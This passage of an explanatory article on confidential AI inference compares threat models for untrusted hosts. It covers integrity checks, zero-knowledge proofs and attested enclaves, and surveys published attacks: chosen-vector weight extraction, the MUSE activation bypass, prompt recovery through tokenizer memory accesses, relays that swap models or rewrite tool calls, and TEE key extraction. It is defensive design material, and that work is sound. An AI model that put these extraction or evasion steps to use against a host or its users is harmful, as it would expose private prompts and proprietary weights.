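# Confidential AI inference on an untrusted server: honest-but-curious and malicious hosts, Freivalds' algorithm and zero-knowledge proofs

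## Who runs the model, who holds the data and what needs checking

Confidential AI inference means running a trained AI model on someone else's machine while keeping secrets from whoever operates that machine. During inference, the machine computes an answer from a prompt and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers fixed by training. The secret may be the prompt and the answer, the weights, or all of these. People who cannot see the machine usually also want evidence that it ran the right model and returned the real result, and secrecy alone does not provide that evidence.

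Most users have little choice but to rely on another party's hardware. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $0.55 million to $1 million for the cluster needed to run Kimi K3, a large model whose weights anyone may download.

### The parties

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, distinguishes three parties. The owner of the weights, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to keep them secret from the other two. The client supplies the prompt and wants to keep it and the answer private. The host operates the machine and wants to be able to assure the others that it cannot read what passes through. One organisation often fills two of these roles. For example, a company that serves its own model from its own data centre is both owner and host. If the weights are public, the owner no longer needs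 to keep them secret.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three providers showed signs of leaking prompts. Over several months, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login credentials, so if anyone tried the credentials, the researchers could work out which prompt had leaked. After the report, OpenRouter, a reseller that forwards requests to many hosts, removed three providers and withdrew its "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints.

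Wrong results are hard to catch because a plausible answer from a cheap model looks much like one from an expensive model. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, describe a dishonest provider that swaps in a weaker model and charges for the stronger one. *NanoZK* (2026) also describes providers that quantise the model without saying so (storing its weights at lower precision to save money) or fabricate outputs. A host that only watches is called honest-but-curious, and one that may also send wrong results is called malicious.

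### Four arrangements

The simplest design to describe puts the whole model inside an enclave. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that shields its code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would let an operator watch the program run. To show which code it is running, the enclave provides an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware. The attestation contains hashes (short fingerprints) of the program and the software beneath it, which the client compares with published values. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the client checks the attestation, takes a public key from it and encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The owner's key server can likewise withhold the key to the encrypted weights until it has checked an attestation. Some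 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, now support enclaves natively, including Nvidia's H100. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, lists Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as companies that sell such a service, and reports that OpenAI was testing private inference in November 2026.

Where the GPU has no such protection, an enclave on the ordinary processor (the CPU) can run the sensitive steps and send the heavy arithmetic to the untrusted GPU. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) describes an early system of this kind for image classifiers. In their comparison, an unprotected GPU processed at least 50 times as many inputs per second as a CPU enclave running the whole network. The gap persists for language models on newer enclaves, and *SpliTEE* (2026) gives it as the reason for splitting the work. The enclave protects only the part of the model that stays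 inside it.

The adversary varies within this arrangement. *SpliTEE* gives the GPU the weights but must keep the prompt hidden from it. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) analyses a scheme for models that run on a user's own device. That scheme must hide the weights from the device's owner, so the enclave disguises them before the GPU receives them. Talaria, the system in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), divides the model differently. An enclave the size of a virtual machine runs every step that uses no weights, while the weights stay on the cloud provider's GPU.

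The third arrangement needs no special hardware. A client with a laptop or phone uses a model with open weights on a strong server, does the light steps itself and leaves the heavy ones to the host. The client could in principle run everything, only far too slowly: Merbaum and colleagues found that a 128-token answer from Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, took close to an hour on their laptop. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

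In the last arrangement the client never sees the weights, as with most commercial chatbots. Here the provider can publish a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them so that it cannot change them later without detection. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) sets out the usual protocol. The architecture A is public and the weights W are private. For each prompt x the provider returns an answer y and a proof π, and the client runs

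Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π),

which accepts exactly when some weights W match the commitment Com(W) and make the architecture produce y from x. The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of that claim. Acceptance ties the answer to whatever the provider committed to. Whether those weights belong to the model the client believes it is paying for is a separate matter.

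### What the host computes

A transformer, the current type of language model, is a stack of similar layers. For every token, each layer takes in a vector of numbers called a hidden state and outputs a new one. A layer in Qwen3-32B works as follows.

1. Normalisation rescales the hidden state to a standard size.
2. A product with the first weight matrix yields three vectors for the token: a query, a key and a value.
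3. Attention compares the query with the keys of this token and all earlier ones. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer averages the value vectors with those weights. In symbols, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a query vector.
4. A product with the second weight matrix follows, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state.
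5. After another normalisation, a product with the third weight matrix expands the vector.
6. An activation function bends the numbers individually, so that the layers do not collapse into one large matrix.
7. A product with the fourth weight matrix shrinks the vector again, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state.

Qwen3-32B has 64 such layers and a final matrix used to score every possible next token, so each pass through the model requires 4 × 64 + 1 = 257 products with weight matrices.

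The model makes these passes in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, one pass processes all the prompt tokens together, so each weight matrix multiplies another matrix with one column per token. In decoding, the model generates the answer one token at a time, and each pass multiplies the weight matrices by a single vector. *FAST-Prefill* (2026) points out that the formulas are identical and only the shape of the input changes. Freivalds' algorithm, the best-known randomised test of a matrix product, takes far less computation than multiplying two large matrices, but in its plain form it saves nothing on the matrix-vector products in decoding. The machine also has to read all the weights from memory for every generated token, whereas in prefill it reads them once for the whole prompt.

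Multiplying by weights usually accounts for most of a language model's computation. *Dripper* (2025) gives a standard estimate for hidden states of length d. A layer holds about 12d² weights, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 24d² operations. For d = 4,096, that is about 403 million operations per layer and token. Softmax needs roughly five operations per attention score, according to *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026). With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), that comes to 160,000 operations per layer and token, or 0.04% of the operations on weights. *Dripper* estimates that softmax, normalisation, the initial lookup of token vectors and the final scoring matrix together typically take under 5% of the total.

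Attention also includes two matrix products in step 3 that involve no weights and take more operations as the text gets longer. In prefill they add about 4dN operations per layer and token for a prompt of N tokens. In the example above, this is 4% of the operations in the weight products at 1,000 tokens, an equal number at 24,576 tokens (6d), and four times as many at 100,000 tokens. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives the same attention term and a slightly smaller weight term, 4d²(5 + R), where R is the width of the keys and values relative to the queries. R is below one in models that share keys and values between heads, so in those models the two terms become equal at a slightly shorter prompt length.

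A designer who plans to leave the steps that usually take little compute to the client or the enclave should therefore consider prompt length. For short and medium prompts, it works well for the host to do the multiplications by the weight matrices and the trusted side to do everything else.

### Integrity, input privacy and weight privacy

Tramèr and Boneh define integrity, input privacy and weight privacy separately. Integrity means that the client either obtains the correct output of the agreed computation or rejects the result, except with some small probability. Input privacy means that the host learns nothing about the prompt. Merbaum and colleagues formalize this by requiring that a simulator, a program that never sees the input, can produce messages that the server cannot feasibly tell from the real ones. Weight privacy means that the weights stay hidden from the host if the client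 or a third party owns them, and from the client if the host owns them.

A system can have any one of weight privacy, integrity and input privacy without the other two. An ordinary closed chatbot service has only weight privacy, since the client cannot see the weights, the host reads every prompt and nobody checks the answers. *Maverick* has a verification-only mode that gives only integrity, since the client checks the matrix products but the weights are public and the server sees the prompt. A system with public weights has only input privacy if the client adds random numbers to each input so that the host cannot read it (a mask), then removes their effect from the result without checking it. The host learns nothing about the prompt but can return any numbers.

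| Design | Integrity | Prompt hidden from host | Weights hidden from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary closed service | no | no | client |
| Open weights, products checked | yes | no | nobody |
| Open weights, masked inputs, no check | no | yes | nobody |
| Closed weights, proof with each answer | yes | no | client |
| Masked inputs, disguised weights, no check | no | yes | untrusted GPUs |
| Enclave that masks and checks the GPU's work | yes | yes | client |
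| Whole model in an enclave | yes | yes | client and host |

*NanoZK* is an example of closed weights with a proof. Its proofs can hide the prompt from an outside auditor, but the provider still computes on the prompt in the clear, as any standard service does. MOSAIC, a 2026 system that Merbaum and colleagues compare with their own, hides both the prompt and the model from the untrusted GPUs but does not verify their results. Every "yes" in the last row of the table depends on the enclave hardware and the software inside it.

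### Why the check must cost less than the work

Recomputing a result checks it but defeats the purpose of outsourcing the work. A client that could reasonably run the model itself would not have needed the host, and an enclave that repeats the GPU's multiplications gains nothing by offloading them. A client that never sees the weights cannot repeat the computation at all. *TensorCommitments* (2026) therefore examines whether a lightweight client can check an inference without re-running the model.

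Such a check is measured by its completeness and its soundness error. Completeness is the probability that the check accepts a correct result, and it should be one or very close to it so that honest hosts pass. Soundness error is the largest probability that the check accepts a wrong result. In their tests of single products, Merbaum and colleagues aim for a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and their bound holds even against a server with unlimited computing power. Other systems, including *NanoZK*, assume that the host cannot solve certain hard mathematical problems.

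Many of these checks work in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, added and multiplied modulo a prime p. With p = 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2 and 5 × 3 = 1. Nothing is rounded, so two correct computations agree exactly and any difference means there is an error. Models normally compute with rounded decimals, so a system that uses a field must first convert weights and inputs to integers. Tramèr and Boneh use p = 2²⁴ − 3, and Merbaum and colleagues use a 31-bit prime.

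How much time the client saves by checking a product instead of computing it depends on the size of the matrix. Merbaum and colleagues timed their protocol on square matrices, using one processor thread and counting the client's work for both checking the product and hiding the input. For a matrix with 256 rows, the client spent 0.14 milliseconds on a product that takes 0.02 milliseconds to compute directly, so outsourcing was slower. Outsourcing starts to save time between 1,024 and 2,048 rows. At 16,384 rows, the client spent 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 for the multiplication, a speedup of 18.6 times. A matrix of that size also needs a one-time preparation that takes 273 seconds. A client that did the preparation itself would need about 2,100 products with the same matrix to recover that time, though for public weights someone else can prepare the matrix and publish the result.

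The host's extra work also matters. Tramèr and Boneh cite a study of paired chips, one trusted and one not, in which the untrusted chip proved its results with a general-purpose proof system. This broke even only if the trusted chip's technology was more than two decades behind. Traffic can also become the limit. When the server streams the result of every product in Qwen3-32B so that the client can check it, each generated token requires 13.8 megabytes of traffic.

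## Deciding whether the host only watches or may also deviate

Checking a host's results takes time and network traffic, and a client that trusts the host to compute correctly can skip the check. Cryptographers describe this trust with an adversary model, which specifies what the other party might do and therefore what a protocol must withstand. The two standard models are the honest-but-curious host and the malicious host. A covert host falls between them and cheats only when it expects not to be caught.

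### The three models

An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) host follows the protocol exactly but tries to work out secrets from what it sees. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2018) defines the host's view as its own inputs, the random numbers it drew and all the messages it received. A protocol is private against such a host if a simulator can imitate this view without the secret, as in the earlier definition of input privacy. The host can then learn nothing from the real view that it couldn't have learned from the imitation.

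Masking is a simple example. Suppose the client wants to hide the number 5. It picks a uniformly random integer r from 0 to 6 and sends 5 + r modulo 7. Each of the seven possible messages has probability 1/7, as it would if the secret were 2. A simulator can therefore produce exactly the same distribution without the secret, by sending a random integer from 0 to 6. This means the host would learn nothing about the secret from the message, even with unlimited computing power.

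The simulator receives everything the protocol allows the host to know, including any output meant for the host. A simulation proof therefore does not limit what the host can infer from that output.

A malicious host has the same view and may also deviate from the protocol in any way. In the textbook, the security proof for this case must also cover the honest parties' results, since a deviating host can affect them. It must also allow for a host with no fixed input, since a malicious party can run the protocol on any input. Most protocols in this model offer "security with abort", meaning the client gets either the correct result or an error. An error is always possible because the host can refuse to send its last message, and no calculation by the client can force the host to send it.

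Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), introduced the covert model for companies and institutions that would cheat if they could but cannot afford the embarrassment of exposure. Its central quantity is the deterrence factor ε. Whenever a host attempts to cheat, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε. The host may still succeed in the remaining cases, and then it may learn the secret or bias the result. Suppose a host gains g from a cheat that goes unnoticed and loses c when caught. Cheating leaves it worse off on average only if

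εc > (1 − ε)g.

The penalty must exceed the gain if ε = 1/2, and must be more than 99 times the gain if ε = 0.01.

### What hosts can do during inference

Any host can read the memory and traffic outside the protected part of the model and store them for later analysis. A host that deviates can also swap in a cheaper model, alter results, replay old messages or withhold answers.

Researchers have found signs of model swapping among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares the answers of unofficial services with known models' characteristic answers. One service advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared answers to factual questions from 20 relays, which are services that pass requests on to a model provider, with answers from the official services.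 They flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the ten others. The flags do not prove swapping, because a relay that uses the right model would also fail the comparison if it changed the instructions or settings or returned stored answers. The difference between the price groups could also be chance (p = 0.07).

Altered results can do more damage than a weaker model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a relay that decrypts traffic can rewrite tool calls, the instructions a model uses to trigger other software. The relay can also do this only under certain conditions, so that ordinary tests miss it. Wu and colleagues found no confirmed case of injected harmful content in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests. But four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, and five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than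 the official service did for the same request.

Replay matters most when the trusted side uses random masks, because a host that makes the trusted side reuse a mask learns the difference between the two values it hides. Withholding is easy to notice but hard to tell from an ordinary outage.

A covert host would choose among these options according to the risk. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a provider that minimises its serving cost while avoiding detection, at three levels of skill. The least skilled provider swaps the model and ignores the possibility of tests. A more careful one recognises known test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model, so a test it can recognise gives no evidence about how it treats ordinary requests. The most skilled imitates the genuine model's distribution of short answers. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), keeping the test prompts secret helps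 only for a while, because they can leak or the provider can infer them from repeated tests.

### Why a privacy proof can fail

A security proof against an honest-but-curious host covers only the messages that arise when everyone follows the protocol. If the host sends something else, the trusted side computes on values outside the proof, and its reply may reveal more.

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this gap. In its setting, the server owns secret weights and the client deviates, but the same reasoning applies to any untrusted party. In the attacked systems, each intermediate value exists only as two random-looking shares, one held by each party, which add up to the value. Between the matrix products, the network applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so destroys information about the weights.

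Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues' *MUSE* slides show how the client gets around this. Suppose the value before ReLU is −3, so an honest run would give 0. The client adds 10 to its own share, which makes the value 7, and ReLU leaves 7 unchanged. The client then subtracts 10 from its share of the result to get −3. Doing this at every layer removes the activation functions and leaves a purely linear network, whose weights the client can find by solving equations. The attack recovered the weights exactly, with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only ordinary outputs. The original privacy proofs were correct, but they assumed that the client would follow the protocol.

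### A protected layer that accepts vectors from the host

The danger is easiest to see in a single layer. Suppose an enclave holds a secret weight matrix W. The host runs the layers before it, sends the enclave a hidden state x and receives y = Wx. Let

W = [2 −1; 3 4],

where the semicolon separates the rows. A malicious host ignores the real hidden states and sends (1, 0). The reply is (2, 3), the first column of W. It then sends (0, 1), receives (−1, 4) and has the whole matrix.

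A host that deviates can recover a layer's weight matrix W by sending the enclave d chosen vectors, where d is the length of the hidden states. For d = 4,096, a single request is enough, because the host sends one column per prompt token during prefill. If it sends the 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix, the enclave returns W.

An honest-but-curious host could do nearly the same. Suppose two real hidden states happen to be (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the replies are (0, 11) and (5, 13). Writing the inputs as the columns of X and the replies as the columns of Y gives Y = WX, and so

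W = YX⁻¹ = [0 5; 11 13] · [−0.2 0.6; 0.4 −0.2] = [2 −1; 3 4].

The host can recover this layer's weights from just d hidden states that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Assuming that the host only watches therefore does not make the layer safe. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to explain why a simple split of a model between a trusted and an untrusted machine fails to protect the weights. A malicious host mainly gains speed and accuracy. Real hidden states may be nearly dependent, in which case rounding errors grow as the host solves the equations and it needs more data. A malicious host avoids that problem by choosing the vectors itself.

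Jain and colleagues avoid the leak by never showing the host a real intermediate value. They split each weight matrix into a sensitive part, which stays on the trusted machine, and a remainder, which the host receives. The trusted machine masks each hidden state before the host multiplies it by the remainder. This suffices against an honest-but-curious host. To handle a malicious host, they add a randomised check of each product. Without the check, the host could add a chosen error at one layer and see how the model's final output changed, because the protocol gives the host that output.

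### If only the final token leaves the protected part

The equations above need the full vector y. If every layer from the protected one onwards runs in secret, the untrusted party receives only the chosen token, which carries much less information. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each carries up to 65,536 bits, whereas one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix at 16 bits per weight holds about 268 million bits, so recovering it exactly would take at least 15.8 million tokens instead of 4,096 vectors, assuming that the weights cannot be compressed. Fewer tokens would be needed if the protected part also returned probabilities for the possible tokens.

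The choice between an honest-but-curious and a malicious host makes a larger difference here. Suppose the protected part is just the final matrix, which has one row of weights per token and computes each token's score, and the highest-scoring token is the output. A malicious host can change the matrix's input in small steps until the output flips from one token to another. At that point the two tokens' scores are equal, which gives the host one linear equation about their rows. An honest-but-curious host sees only the inputs that users' prompts produce, and these rarely fall on such a boundary. Protecting more layers makes the equations nonlinear and the attack harder.

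Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, face this problem in a real design called MARILL. The client runs a model's early layers, whose weights are public, and so takes the place of the host in the example. It submits the resulting hidden states to the private later layers, which run under secure multi-party computation, a set of methods for computing jointly on data that the parties keep secret from each other. This computation outputs only tokens. Rathee and colleagues prove the design secure against a client that follows the protocol, but warn that a malicious client could submit a hidden state that no text would produce in order to learn about the weights. It could also continue from a different token than the one the model generated. They propose that the client prove in zero knowledge that each hidden state comes from actual tokens and that each new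 token matches the last one generated.

Anyone allowed to query a model can collect its answers and train a copy on them. Jain and colleagues therefore count a split of the weights as safe if the host's share gives it no real advantage over someone who can only send queries.

### What published systems assume

*Confidential Prompting* (Gim, Li and Zhong, 2024) considers two honest-but-curious providers, one with ordinary computing resources and one with unlimited resources. Each user has a protected virtual machine in the cloud, which processes the prompt and stores its attention keys and values. The provider generates the answer outside this virtual machine. Each new token depends on attention to the prompt, so the virtual machine computes that part and returns only the result to the provider.

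Gim and colleagues aim to hide the entire prompt from a provider with ordinary resources. A provider with unlimited resources might reconstruct the prompt from the returned values, so against that provider they protect only sensitive segments such as names. The virtual machine creates λ decoy prompts with plausible false details and processes them alongside the real one. The provider can then pick out the real prompt with probability 1/(λ + 1) plus a small error term, or about one in eight with seven decoys.

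Both versions depend on the provider sending the correct queries. The virtual machine returns softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V for a query q that the provider computes, where K and V come from the secret prompt. A malicious provider could send q = 0, which weights every token equally, and receive the average of the value vectors. A q with a very large norm would put almost all the weight on one token and return roughly that token's value vector. In the first layer this vector depends mainly on the token itself, so a provider that knows the weights could look the token up. This is the chosen-vector attack applied to the prompt, and Gim and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the provider follows the prescribed steps.

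Rathee and colleagues report that earlier secure-computation systems for language models all assumed semi-honest parties. Even under that assumption, the best system they cite needed 23 seconds and 15.9 gigabytes of communication to produce the first token from a model with 137 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Newer work drops the assumption that servers run the prescribed code. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from DFA, a design in which two servers run a model together. DFA's security argument requires both servers to run the prescribed code. The design uses function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys, one per server. Each server evaluates its own key, the two outputs add up to the function's value, and neither key alone reveals the function. A small trusted module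 beside each server's GPU generates the keys.

Xue and colleagues list ten ways a malicious host could attack such a design. For instance, it could add an error to an intermediate value just before the network compares that value with a threshold. Whether the answer changes depends on how close the hidden value was to the threshold, so the host learns something about that value. The host could also swap the contents of a memory buffer after the module had checked them, or ask for an output before the check was complete. Attestation doesn't prevent these attacks, because it shows what code the module runs, not whether the GPU outside it multiplied correctly.

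Their system, VIGOR-DFA, blocks eight of the ten if at most one of the two hosts is malicious and both modules remain intact. A host that owns one of the inputs can still choose it freely, and any host can still refuse to answer. In their performance model, VIGOR-DFA takes 3.83 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model, compared with 1.42 seconds for DFA.

| System | Who may deviate | What stays secret | Slowdown compared with a semi-honest version |
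|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Prompting* (Gim and colleagues) | nobody | prompt, weights | not applicable |
| MARILL (Rathee and colleagues) | nobody; extension proposed | prompt, private weights | not measured |
| Muse (Lehmkuhl and colleagues) | client | client's input, weights | 1.7 to 2.2 times (online phase) |
| SLIP-SEC (Jain and colleagues) | host | sensitive part of the weights | not measured |
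| VIGOR-DFA (Xue and colleagues) | one of two hosts | inputs, weights | 2.5 to 3.5 times (modelled, local network) |

### Arguments for and against trusting the host to follow the protocol

Speed is the most concrete argument for the honest-but-curious assumption. The slowdowns in the table are modest, but they add to the running time of protocols that are already slow. The assumption is also a useful first step in designing a protocol, because many protocols that guard against malicious parties extend an honest-but-curious one. Jain and colleagues add a check to their own masked protocol, and Muse builds on an earlier system, Delphi.

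The honest-but-curious model also fits some real situations, such as the textbook's example of parties who will act honestly but cannot guarantee that nobody will break into their storage later. A cloud company with careful staff and long-lived logs is in a similar position. If the logs contain only masked values, a later thief learns nothing from them.

People also defend the assumption by pointing to the host's reputation, its contracts and outside audits. These give a host good reason to avoid being caught, but they only deter cheating if someone can detect it. A customer who cannot tell a swapped model from the real one cannot prove a breach of contract in court, and a software audit covers only what was running on the day of the audit. Reputation and contracts therefore support the covert model, and a designer who relies on them still needs a check with a known deterrence factor.

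The first reason to doubt that the host only watches is that it can save money by deviating. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) describes a "lazy" cloud that saves computation on every request by running a simpler, less accurate model.

Someone else may also control the company's machines, so the host may deviate even if the company is honest. Ghodsi and colleagues consider malware that changes results, for example so that a face-recognition system admits certain people. An employee with administrator rights could do the same. Xue and colleagues point out that the operating system, the GPU driver and the network software are the easiest components to subvert, and all the data passes through them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues design the auditing system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) for a provider that is either misbehaving or compromised. Running the model in an enclave only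 narrows the problem, because an attack on an enclave can begin with unexpected input from the host, as Huang, Kao and colleagues note in *EXIA* (2026).

Aumann and Lindell conclude that the semi-honest model suits only parties who essentially trust each other and worry mainly about accidental leaks. The assumption is useless for integrity, because a host that follows the protocol returns correct results by definition. It can be reasonable for privacy, as long as the trusted side does not compute replies from values the host supplies.

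### How to choose

A designer can settle on a model by working through the following steps for each machine outside the protected part.

1. **Find out who gains from deviating.** List everyone who could control the machine, including staff, resellers and intruders. For each of them, estimate the computing cost saved per answer, the value of the secret and the value of steering the result.
2. **Ask whether deviation would show.** Name the check that would fail, who runs it and how likely it is to catch a single attempt. If the host can recognise the test requests, count its chance of being caught on ordinary requests as zero.
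3. **Estimate what one wrong result costs.** Include the results that the client would act on before a later check exposed them.
4. **List every reply that the trusted side sends to the host.** If any reply depends on a value from the host, work out what a chosen value would reveal.

Suppose a hospital's research group runs an open-weight model on its university's cluster to summarise notes that a doctor will read anyway. The operator gains nothing from wrong summaries and the doctor would probably notice them, so the main risk is that someone else reads the notes. The honest-but-curious model is adequate if the client only sends masked data and never responds to the host's results in a way that could reveal the notes.

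A shop that buys product descriptions from a discount reseller should assume a covert host, because the reseller saves money on every swapped answer. Suppose it saves one cent per swap, and the shop checks a random 2% of answers with a test that always exposes a swap. By the inequality above, cheating loses money on average if exposure costs the reseller more than 49 cents, and losing the shop's business would cost far more. The occasional poor description before a swap is caught does the shop little harm.

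A bank whose model approves payments needs to assume a malicious host. An intruder could gain more from one altered approval than the hosting company would lose to any penalty, and the intruder wouldn't have to pay that penalty. The bank should verify each result before releasing the money. The owner of a protected layer that returns full vectors to the host should also assume a malicious host, even if wrong answers would do no harm, because the host could send the layer chosen vectors and work out the weights from the outputs.

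## What attested hardware covers and where it stops

A designer who expects a malicious host can first try running the whole model inside attested hardware, so that the host can neither read nor alter anything. This usually means a confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough to hold an operating system and the inference program. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and is meant to stop the host's software from changing it. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that such hardware separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. The client no longer has to trust the cloud provider but must trust the chipmakers.

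### From boot to encrypted prompt

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a design. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a working open-source prototype on an Intel TDX server with one Nvidia H100 GPU in its protected mode. The following chain draws on both.

1. Measured boot: as the machine starts, the hardware hashes the firmware, the operating system and the inference program. A modified program produces a different hash, which gives the client a basis for checking integrity.
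2. Attestation report: the signature on these hashes traces back to the manufacturer, so the host cannot quietly run a different program (integrity), including one that copies prompts (privacy).
3. Key release: once the owner's key server has checked the report, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this enclave can open. This keeps the weights private. OpenPcc has no such step, since it runs a model with public weights.
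4. Link to the GPU: the CPU and GPU set up an encrypted session, so the host cannot read the data that passes between them. For integrity, the GPU supplies its own attestation report, which shows that it runs the expected firmware with debugging switched off.
5. Encrypted prompt: after checking the reports, the client encrypts the prompt for the enclave. OpenPcc uses AES-GCM, which hides a message and also exposes any change to it, so the prompt and answer have both privacy and integrity in transit.

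A genuine report is useless if the host can put its own public key next to it, because the client would then encrypt the prompt for the host. OpenPcc prevents this by tying the key to the report. The enclave generates a key pair at startup and submits the public key when it asks for a report. Intel's verification service then signs a token containing

SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key),

where the nonce is a fresh random number and ‖ means joining the two strings. The client computes the same hash from the key it received and stops if the values differ.

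The key server must be as secure as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder with access to the model owner's administrator account could edit the service's access policy and decrypt the weights. Running a key server elsewhere removes that risk but is difficult to engineer. A third option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it leave.

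### What the protection costs

*OpenPcc* tested Llama-3 8B, a small open model, on the same serving setup with the hardware protections on and off, across 16 combinations of prompt length (32 to 1,024 tokens) and batch size (1 to 64 requests at once). The protections increased the time to the first token by a median of 6.73%. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt, where the GPU has so little to do that fixed overhead dominates. The protections slowed generation of the remaining tokens by a median of 3.78%.

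Obtaining an attestation token takes about two seconds (2,032 milliseconds), but many requests can share one token during the five minutes it is valid. With 100 requests per token, attestation adds an average of 2,032/100 + 1.53 ≈ 21.9 milliseconds per request, where 1.53 milliseconds is the client's own checking time. For comparison, *OpenPcc* cites THOR, which computes on encrypted data without trusted hardware and generates about 0.2 text tokens per second.

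These figures are for one GPU. Large models need several, and the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of the connections between GPUs.

### Reading prompts from memory accesses

Memory encryption hides what a program stores but not which parts of memory it uses. *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, used this leak to recover prompts during tokenisation, when a program splits text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. Each entry has a fixed place in memory, so the sequence of places the program reads reveals the text. Tokenisation normally runs on the CPU, so a confidential GPU does not prevent the attack.

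The host traces the lookups with functions that TDX provides for managing memory. It blocks the memory pages that hold the table, and when the virtual machine accesses one, the processor pauses the virtual machine and reports the page to the host. The host unblocks that page, lets the virtual machine continue, and then tests which 64-byte pieces of the page are in the processor's cache. This narrows the lookup to one or a few tokens.

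The host first needs a map of the table, which stays valid until the program restarts. Hornetz and colleagues built one by sending about 4,000 prompts of their own, which took roughly six hours for Llama 3.2. They then reconstructed 500 questions, observing each only once. On average, the reconstructions were 91.5% similar to the original text for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, and 287 and 316 of them were perfect. When the prompts were invented personal profiles, they obtained the complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases for Llama 3.2 and 93.6% for Gemma 3.

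The tests covered one inference program, llama.cpp, in a virtual machine with a single processor core. A busy server might produce noisier traces. Model size matters little because the attack targets the tokeniser's table.

The host returns correct answers, so no integrity check would catch it, but it isn't purely passive because it blocks pages and sends its own prompts. Hornetz and colleagues also tested a defence, a table in which every lookup produces the same pattern of memory accesses. Lookups became 53 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token, so a designer can accept the slowdown.

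### Software attacks that break integrity

In 2026, researchers broke the isolation of confidential virtual machines on AMD processors in several ways. *SKYFALL* describes how an attacker who controls the host's software can sample such a machine's data from the processor's cache.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that breaks integrity as well. When the server starts, AMD's security processor sets up a table that records who may access each page of memory. The host changes the routing inside the chip so that writes to this table go to a device it controls. The startup checks pass, but the real protections remain uninitialised. The host can then read and change the virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

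*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how to recover the secret seed behind the key that signs attestation reports on EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives the signing key by repeatedly hashing this 256-bit seed, with fewer rounds for newer firmware, so old firmware cannot compute the key of a newer version. The seed is stored in fuses that software cannot read, but code on the security processor can write to them. Writing a 1 to a bit changes the derived key only if that bit was 0. An attacker can therefore write one bit, restart, compare the keys and repeat until all 256 bits are known. Updating the firmware afterwards does not help, because the seed also yields the key for the updated version.

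Manufacturers can patch many other flaws. Google reviewed Intel's TDX in 2025 and found vulnerabilities in the version then in use. Intel says it has fixed them all. A patch protects the client only if the client rejects unpatched machines. OpenPcc's client accepts processors whose status is "OutOfDate", so a designer who copies the system should tighten that rule.

### Physical attacks on memory and attestation keys

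The cheapest physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In 2025, researchers demonstrated Battering RAM with an interposer that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The board makes two addresses point to the same place in memory. Intel (2025) says the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX, its older enclave technology, so it breaks both privacy and integrity.

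Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built an interposer for newer DDR5 memory for under $1,000. It only records traffic, but that is enough because the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. While Intel's attestation software signs a report, it looks up precomputed values in a table, and a one-time secret number k determines which entries it uses. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each entry and matched the later lookups against it, which gave them k. A signature of this type satisfies

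s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n,

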